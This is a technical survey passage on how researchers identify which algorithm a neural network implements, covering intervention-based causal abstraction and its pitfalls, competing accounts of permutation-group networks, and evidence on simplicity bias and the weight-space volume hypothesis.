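Another response is to check that the surviving explanations agree about the interventions that matter. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with a set of candidate explanations and apply an intervention for which these predict different results. They discard the explanations that the actual result contradicts, and repeat until the remaining explanations predict the same result for every intervention up to a chosen size. If the original set included the correct explanation, all the remaining ones agree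 with it on those interventions.

They tested this on image classifiers trained only on digits whose ink colour matched their size. Networks that use shape and networks that use colour behave identically on such images, but an average of 13.6 interventions per image were enough to determine what each network had detected. The guarantee fails if the true description is not among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could return a false certificate without warning, and 20 extra random interventions exposed only 69% of these false certificates.

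### How much freedom the mapping should have

Network A shows how a mapping can create a second explanation. It outputs p + q, where p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). The same layer can also be described by p and n = q − p, which always equals −x. To swap in p from the source input 2 while keeping n at 0.5, its value for the base input −0.5, we set p to 2 and q to 2.5. A then outputs 4.5, matching C's algorithm. Every other swap in these coordinates also matches. A therefore implements both algorithms if the map can be any invertible linear map, and the earlier difference between A and C disappears. If the map can only be a rotation, A no longer fits C's algorithm.

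Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that produces it.
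- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input leaves a unique pattern, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the whole input from it. The map can then send each swapped combination to a pattern that happens to produce the required answer. Such a map can contain the algorithm even if the network does not. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

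In their experiments, however, training did find such maps, even for networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Among the Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Yet complex nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in models of every size, even when the models' weights were random. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data.

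As a remedy, Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410M model, and their success roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. If the network might encode the variables in another way, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

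Even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested Pythia-1B for a false rule of grammar, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). The model does not follow this rule. But one direction in its activity separates masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction shifts its prediction between "is" and "are". A map can connect the two directions, so that swapping the subject's gender also moves the activity along the verb direction. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates, and swaps made through it strongly shifted the model's predictions toward the verbs the rule requires.

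The researchers found a more plausible false explanation in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations had failed to find a variable for carrying the one, but the swaps succeeded with the slightly freer map. For example, replacing the supposed variable in 27 + 64, which needs a carry, with its value from 18 + 11, which does not, changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions containing this supposed variable from the model's activity, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy. Addition therefore hardly depends on them, unless other parts of the model compensate for their loss. A related theorem shows that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions, so limiting the map reduces the problem but does not remove it.

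A failed swap may only mean that the allowed maps were too simple. Researchers who claim that two networks implement different algorithms should therefore state which maps they allowed and show that each network's algorithm fails in the other network under the same maps.

### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

Researchers have also given different explanations of nearly identical networks. These networks learn a task that resembles modular addition but uses permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and outputs the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the standard set-up, with 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs for training and the other 8,640 for testing.

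Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks represent the two permutations as matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the proposal does not explain how those units carry out the multiplication.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined the same kind of network and disagreed. They found that most units respond to cosets, which here are sets of permutations that share some property, such as moving object 5 to position 1. One of their examples is a unit that tests for this property in the combined permutation. Suppose that the permutation applied first moves object 5 to position k, and that the one applied next moves whatever is in position m to position 1. The combination has the property exactly when k = m. The unit receives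 one number for k and another for m:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only when k = m. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second unit with reversed signs to reliably distinguish "equal" from "unequal". The network runs 25 of these tests, one for each combination of object and position, and together they identify the answer.

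Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of individual units but not how the units work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. The most common kind of matrix in this task rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one unit for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and the units' combined output is largest for the correct answer. A unit fits this account if and only if it has both the matrix property and the coset property.

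To compare the explanations, they turned each one into a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how much higher this network scores the correct answer than the best wrong one. It then calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible deviation, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make this proof faster than trying every pair of permutations, because it identifies which cases are alike.

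Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which answered every pair correctly. Testing every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. The program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues do not treat this result as a refutation of the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

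The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Inspection showed that the new explanation fails in 45 networks, either because some pairs of vectors have no unit or because a quantity that should be the same in every unit varies. The matrix and coset accounts were partial descriptions of the same networks, so the dispute between them was not evidence that networks differ. However, the 100 networks do differ from one another, even though they all compute the same function and have both properties that the earlier studies reported.

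Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that cannot work as the coset account describes, and the results still favored the account. The interventions' success was therefore only weak support, although their failure could have counted strongly against the account.

### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

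If a network has many acceptable descriptions, it may be easier to check whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call this interpretive equivalence. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so they use samples. Starting from a network h₁, they alter parts that do not contribute to the task, which gives a variant h₁* that should still use the same algorithm. They do the same for the other network, h₂. Then they check whether h₁ has more similar representations to its own variant than to h₂, and whether h₂ has more similar representations to its own variant than to h₁. If the algorithms are equivalent, each answer should be "yes" about half the time. After n rounds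 with s "yes" answers in total, the score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

One hundred rounds give 200 comparisons. The congruity is 0.9 if 110 of them favour the network's own variant, and 0.1 if 190 do. Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that give necessary and sufficient conditions for interpretive equivalence, based on how similar the representations are. A further result relates congruity to the quantities in these bounds.

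They tested the congruity score on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. All the transformers were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

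They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier studies, but models in a family also share their architecture and training data, which could instead explain why their representations are alike. The test with known algorithms is better evidence because the variants of each algorithm in that test had different architectures.

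The method doesn't require writing down an algorithm, but it does require identifying which parts of a network matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from the earlier studies, but the XOR experiments show that a network can have many valid circuits. Congruity also depends on a linear measure of similarity. Between −1 and 1, the hidden layers of A and C are linear functions of each other, apart from a constant, so such a measure cannot tell them apart there.

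### Tools that find different parts on each run

Some methods identify a network's parts automatically, and their results can also depend on a random seed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites earlier findings that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds learn different features. Two researchers using this method can therefore report different parts for the same network.

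Peng's group argues that the most common features are nevertheless stable. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. These experiments varied the dictionary size and the training text, so they do not measure how much the features change with the random seed alone.

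Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activity. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input, and removing any combination of the others has little effect on the output. This training ties the pieces more closely to the model's computation, but because the pieces also come from training, another run could divide the same weights differently.

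Researchers should therefore run such a tool several times on one network, with different seeds, before using it to compare two networks. Any differences between those runs come from the tool, so only a larger difference between the two networks' results is evidence that the networks work differently.

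## Boolean functions and the bias towards simple ones

Interventions can help identify the algorithm in a finished network, but they do not explain why training arrived at it. One proposed explanation is that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, so a search through the weights is likely to end at a simple one. Researchers have tested this on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, because they can list every input and count how often each function appears. They found a very strong bias towards simple functions. This bias helps explain which function a network learns, but not which algorithm it uses to compute that function.

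### Drawing networks at random

The parameter-function map matches each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

A single unit with one binary input x already shows this. Suppose it outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output depends on the sign of b when x = 0 and on the sign of w + b when x = 1. If we draw w and b independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero, every direction in the plane of w and b is equally likely. The lines b = 0 and w + b = 0 cut this plane into four wedges, one for each possible function.

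| Function | Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Angle of the wedge | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 135° | 3/8 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 135° | 3/8 |
| Copy the input | 0 | 1 | 45° | 1/8 |
| Reverse the input | 1 | 0 | 45° | 1/8 |

The unit can compute all four functions, but each constant function is three times as likely as either of the others.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did the same by experiment for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers sampled the weights at random 10 million to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

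If all the functions were equally likely, even 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

By this formula, the most common function makes up about 1% of all draws, and the thousandth most common makes up about one in 89,000. Across all 2^128 functions, the formula's probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because 10 billion draws cannot measure a probability below one in 10 billion. Drawing the weights from a different distribution barely changed the curve.

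### Why common functions must be simple

To relate these probabilities to simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of getting the function f from random weights, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces f's outputs.

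The bound holds because common functions are easy to describe. An efficient code gives shorter names to more common items, so a function with probability 1/1,024 gets a name of about 10 bits. Anyone who knows the network's architecture can work out the code and recover the function from its name. The function's complexity is therefore at most about 10 bits plus the length of a description of the architecture, and a function more complex than this cannot be that common. The argument needs an architecture that is itself easy to describe. It does not prove that a map is biased, because the bound would still hold if every function were equally rare.

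No program can compute K for every function, so Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced it with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of compressing files. They wrote each function as the string of its outputs, with the inputs in numerical order. The method splits this string into words from left to right, where each word is the shortest stretch that it cannot copy from earlier in the string. With n for the length of the string, the complexity is

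K = log₂(n) · (words forwards + words backwards) / 2

except that a constant string gets just log₂(n).

For example, the majority function of three inputs outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the inputs 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111, its outputs are 00010111. The method splits this string into the words 0, 001, 011 and 1, the last of which is incomplete because the string ends there. The reversed string also has four words, and log₂(8) is 3, so the complexity is 3 · 4 = 12.

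| Function of three inputs | Outputs | Words forwards | Words backwards | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 00000000 | | | 3 |
| 1 if all the inputs are 1 | 00000001 | 2 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Copy the first input | 00001111 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Majority | 00010111 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Parity (1 if the number of 1s is odd) | 01101001 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

If a is 1, the upper limit on the probability is 2^(15−3), or 4,096, times lower for parity than for the constant function.

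In the experiment with seven inputs, every common function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The trend also appeared with other measures of complexity, such as the length of the function's shortest logical formula. A larger network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs gave a similar result, with complexity measured by how often a small change to an image changes its label.

The bound limits only how common a complex function can be, so a simple function may still be rare. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give an example with five inputs. The function that copies the fourth input outputs 0011 repeated eight times, and the function that checks whether the last two inputs are equal outputs 1001 repeated eight times. Both have a complexity of 20, but the second never appeared in 100 million draws, and trained networks generalized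 worse on it than on the first. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes having many such simple but improbable outputs as typical of maps with this bias. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), their combined probability is limited because they come from unusually simple inputs to the map, and most inputs are complex.

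### Whether training follows the same odds

Training does not draw weights at random, so the bias might not carry over to trained networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the chance that training with SGD finds a function with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. This is the probability of getting f if we draw weights at random and keep only the networks that fit the whole training set S:

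P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Suppose the single unit above has one training example, in which input 0 gives output 0. Only "always 0" and "copy the input" fit. Their prior probabilities are 3/8 and 1/8, so their posterior probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The training data rule out some functions but do not change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

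In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits. It trained on 10,000 MNIST images until it made no training errors. Mingard and colleagues then identified each network's function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, functions. They trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million samples from the posterior. Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so they approximated the posterior with a formula for infinitely wide networks. (Other researchers have compared SGD with actual random draws on smaller sets of images.)

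| | SGD | Random weights that fit the data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability covered by the 913 functions found both ways | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Average error on the test images | 1.88% | 1.61% |

A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and the two methods usually gave each of these functions probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten. Networks with other architectures and training algorithms, including one that classified film reviews, gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias, and that training details such as batch size make smaller differences.

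The match is less detailed than the figure of 913 shared functions suggests. Under both methods, whether one test image was mislabelled was nearly independent of whether another was. The methods therefore give hundreds of functions similar probabilities largely because they mislabel each of the 100 images at similar rates. Mingard and colleagues also could not measure how likely SGD is to find functions with many errors, because it hardly ever finds them.

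### Weakening the bias

If networks generalize well because of their simplicity bias, weakening the bias should make them generalize worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. A deep tanh network becomes chaotic when its random starting weights are large, and similar inputs can then lead to unrelated outputs. The earlier version of the paper proves that every function is equally likely in the limit of infinitely large weights and infinitely many wide layers.

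They compared ten-layer networks with seven binary inputs, whose starting weights had a standard deviation of either 1 or 8. For each target function, they trained 1,000 networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that chose among them at random would be wrong on half of the test inputs on average.

| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 8 |
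|---|---|---|
| Functions from random weights | Spread almost evenly over all levels of complexity | Mostly complex |
| Typical function learned, compared with the target | Simpler | More complex |
| Generalization on simple targets | Good | Much worse |
| Generalization on very complex targets | Poor | Poor |
| Complexity of the functions found in a task with 100 training inputs | Below about 70 | Above about 70 |

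Even the chaotic networks were strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to

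2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

With α = 1, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.8, a single function of complexity 20 is 2^64 times as likely as one of complexity 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so a random network is about 65,000 (2^16) times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20.

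Larger starting weights also change where training begins, which could affect generalization in other ways. To check whether the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the learned functions would be. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. The predictions closely matched the trained networks for both sizes of starting weights, although the calculation does not include how training works. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, test error also rose as the starting weights grew, but those datasets are too large for the same calculation.

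This bias helps only when the target is simple. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, no learning method beats guessing, so the good results also depend on real data having simple patterns.

### Simple in which language, and simple but wrong

Whether one function is simpler than another depends on how we describe them. If we list the eight possible inputs to a three-input function by how many 1s they contain, in the order 000, 001, 010, 100, 011, 101, 110, 111, then copying the first input gives the string 00010111 and majority gives 00001111. The two functions have swapped strings, so majority is now simpler, with a complexity of 9 compared with 12 for copying the first input.

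Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, because it depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but for short strings this number can be larger than the differences in complexity between functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the order of the inputs hardly matters as long as it is simple. Different measures also agree, so the overall trend is unlikely to come from one choice of description. But that choice can still decide which of two particular functions counts as simpler.

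Parity shows that a function with a short program is not always simple for a network. The program only needs to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. Yet when Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 16 of the 32 possible five-bit inputs, the networks did worse than guessing on the other 16. Networks trained on 100 seven-bit inputs learned parity well.

A simple function can also be the wrong one. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020, from experiments on synthetic data, that too strong a simplicity bias makes networks generalize poorly out of distribution and leaves them vulnerable to adversarial attacks (small input changes designed to cause errors). In the experiments by Lubana and colleagues, the networks that relied on a coloured box instead of the photograph had learned a simple but wrong function of this kind, called a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut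 reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long been hard to solve, even when those solutions succeed on held-out test data.

Later work suggests that the best strength of the bias depends on the task. Teney and colleagues found that the bias varies with a network's activation function (such as ReLU or tanh) and is present even before training. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in CLIP models, partly by making ReLU smoother. They measured the bias by dividing a model's sensitivity to coarse image features by its sensitivity to fine detail. In one model, the smoothest version of ReLU raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.

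After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on out-of-distribution images, while models with a weaker bias better resisted attacks designed for them. The first result seems to conflict with that of Shah and colleagues, but both results could hold for the networks tested. CLIP had already learned from a very large set of images, and sensitivity to coarse features is a different kind of simplicity from having a short description.

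### One function, several algorithms

All of these results concern functions. The toy networks A and C both compute |x| for every number, but by different steps. The parameter-function map sends the weights of both to the same function f, so the probability of f is a sum:

P(f) = P(f computed as in A) + P(f computed as in C) + …

The bound limits the total probability but not how it is divided between the algorithms. K(f) cannot distinguish the algorithms because it depends only on their outputs. More training data cannot distinguish them either, because A and C always fit the same examples, so conditioning on the data multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The same applies to modular addition, where networks with a disc in the first layer and networks with a torus there all give the right answer to every sum. A simplicity bias over functions may help to explain why these networks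 learn to add, but not why their first layers differ.

To extend the argument to algorithms, researchers would first need a map from weights to algorithms. They could record the values of chosen intermediate quantities for every input, along with the outputs, and apply the bound to this longer record. But they would have to decide which records count as the same algorithm, and there is no precise general criterion for that. Without one, two networks that differ only in the order of their units would count as running different algorithms.

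They would also need to measure or calculate how much of the weight space each algorithm occupies, because an upper limit on probability does not show which algorithm is more common. The answer isn't obvious even for A and C. In a layer of 40 units, there are 40 · 39 ways to place A's two units and 40 · 39 · 38 ways to place C's three, so C has 38 times as many arrangements. But each arrangement of C is less likely, because it requires more weights to have particular values. An argument that uses simplicity to predict a trained AI's goals also needs this measurement or calculation, if a goal is part of the system's mechanism and not just a summary of its behaviour.

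Finally, they would have to show that training finds each algorithm about as often as random sampling of the weights does. The comparison between SGD and the posterior does not show this, because it identified each network only by its labels for 100 images. Training could find each function as often as random sampling does, but arrive at one way of computing it more often. In linear networks, for example, the noise in SGD biases training towards some settings of the weights over others that compute exactly the same function.

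## Measuring how much weight space each solution occupies

Random weights compute simple functions most often because those functions fill more of weight space. The volume hypothesis is that training finds networks that generalize for a similar reason: among the weights that fit the training data, far more generalize than don't. If volume also determined which mechanism training finds, researchers could predict the mechanism by measuring volumes. Most tests of the hypothesis have compared networks by accuracy, and their results conflict.

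### Two forms of the hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed the hypothesis after training networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. With small training sets, they found that these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD.

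Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate a strong form of the hypothesis from a weaker one. In the strong form, training draws networks from the Bayesian posterior, with density

p(θ) ∝ ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

Here ρ is the density of the starting weights and L is the loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is false for real networks, partly because gradient descent does not spread networks as the formula requires. Suppose the loss forms a bowl that curves four times as strongly in one direction as in another. With plenty of data, posterior samples spread half as far in the steep direction as in the gentle one. Gradient descent shrinks the distance to the bottom by a factor of e^(−t) in the gentle direction and e^(−4t) in the steep one. By t = 1, the spread in the steep direction is about a twentieth of the spread in the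 gentle one, and the imbalance keeps growing.

The weaker form, which compares whole basins, is that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the probability of starting in the neighbourhood around it, however training distributes networks within that neighbourhood. This is true almost by definition if the neighbourhood consists of every starting point from which training leads to the region. If researchers instead measure the neighbourhood around the finished network, the claim could be false and needs evidence.

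For two low-loss regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds into two parts:

log( P(A)/P(B) ) = log( volume of A / volume of B ) + log( density in A / density in B )

The density is how often training reaches a typical point in a region, relative to random sampling. If region A has 1,000 times the volume of region B, but training reaches a typical point in A a tenth as often as one in B, training is still 100 times as likely to reach A. Volume explains the outcome well when the regions differ more in volume than in density.

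### Guessing weights until they fit

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiment and traced the original result to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so once SGD classifies every example correctly, the loss is already tiny and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks per method on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7.

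| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which class gets the higher score. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. SGD improved nearly all of these networks, even though they already fitted the training images perfectly. With 16 images, then, the networks that generalize best fill only a small part of the weight space that fits the data.

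Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A function that labels at random fits all n two-class examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in 4 billion for n = 32, the largest training set tested.

### Counting networks with Wang–Landau sampling

Physicists have methods for estimating volumes too small to find by guessing. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of them to a small network that learned a spiral-shaped dataset. In most of the weight space with zero training error, the networks had very high test accuracy. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to several tasks and found that the most common networks at a low training loss generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD. According to the journal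 version (2026), the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the two sides disagree because they used different amounts of data. They tested this on networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, and so 2^75,958 settings, far too many to check. The Wang–Landau method estimates g with a random walk:

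1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few weights at random and find the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by f.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with √f, clear the record of visits and continue, until f is almost 1.

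Suppose that among networks that fit the training data, those with 60% test accuracy are 1,000 times as common as those with 80%. At first the walk visits the 60% networks more often, which raises its estimate of how common they are. Once the estimates are right, the walk accepts only one in 1,000 attempted moves from 80% to 60%. This offsets the greater number of networks at 60%, so the walk visits both kinds equally often.

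The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly ("random") with the average accuracy after SGD, for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and network | Random, 30 | SGD, 30 | Random, 300 | SGD, 300 | Random, 600 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% | 55.9% | 66.6% | 78.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
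| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% | 46.2% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 72.9% | 80.0% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% | 58.0% | 68.7% | 83.6% | 77.1% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% | 49.9% | 61.5% | 67.6% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 68.1% | 79.8% |

SGD's average lead falls from 23.2 points with 30 images to 10.2 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data increase.

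The evidence that SGD's lead shrinks with more images is weaker than it appears from the averages. Between 300 and 600 images, the lead grew slightly in three of the six rows. A lead measured in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%. The ratio of errors hardly changed, with random networks making about 1.52 times as many errors as SGD with 30 images and 1.45 times as many with 600. Random sampling never beat SGD, so the experiment did not reproduce the reversal that Yang and colleagues reported.

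Pakman's group also trained the networks with gradient descent on the whole training set at once, which removes the noise from small batches. This did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, so batch noise doesn't explain gradient training's advantage here.

The studies disagree about network size too. As networks got wider, random sampling did better in Pakman's experiments and about the same in Peleg and Hein's. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network, random sampling does worse with more width and better with more depth. Peleg and Hein, however, found that more depth made random networks worse.

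Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that randomly chosen ReLU networks can generalize given enough data. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d can produce the correct answers, and that we draw weights evenly from all those that fit n examples in a larger network of width W and depth D. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most about

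w · d · W · D / n

The bound holds because the large network can contain the small one in very many ways, which together fill a large volume of weight space. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the bound's numerator is 300,000, even though the large network has about 10 million weights. With far fewer than 300,000 examples, the bound gives no guarantee, which is consistent with poor results from random sampling on small training sets.

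Even an accurate count of all solutions might not describe the ones that training finds. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions and Modern Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reviews models in which typical solutions are isolated points. In these models, the solutions that matter most for algorithms are atypical and lie in dense clusters.

### The volume around one trained network

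Scherlis and Belrose measure a smaller volume, that of the region around one trained network where behaviour stays nearly the same. Starting from the trained weights, they move in a straight line in a random direction u until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If r(u) is the distance to that point and n is the number of weights, the volume is

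volume = (S/n) · average of r(u)ⁿ

where S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. With infinitely many directions this would be exact, but with a realistic number it falls short by enormous factors. Imagine a region in 1,000 dimensions that extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the rest. Its true volume is proportional to the product of these distances, 0.01^500 = 10^−1,000. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones stop it after about 0.014. Since 0.014^1,000 is about 10^−1,850, a typical estimate is some 10^850 times too small. Nearly all the volume lies in rare directions that a sample will miss.

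To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and correct for this. They identify these directions using the records of past gradients that Adam, a common variant of SGD, already keeps. An estimate is very unlikely to be far too high, so they treat the largest one as the most accurate. They also weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights, because some weights don't affect behaviour and would make the unweighted volume infinite. The weighted volume is the probability that random starting weights fall inside the region.

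For the language model Pythia 31M, this probability is estimated at one in 10^(3.6×10^8), a number with 360 million zeros. It is unknown how close this estimate is to the true value.

They then compared two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One had an extra term in its loss that pushed it to do badly on a separate set of images, so it fitted the training data but generalized worse. This "poisoned" network had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the other's after about 30,000 steps and was smaller at the end. At about the same time as it fell below, the loss on ordinary validation images and the loss on the separate set diverged strongly. The difference in final volume appeared even when the researchers measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the networks performed alike.

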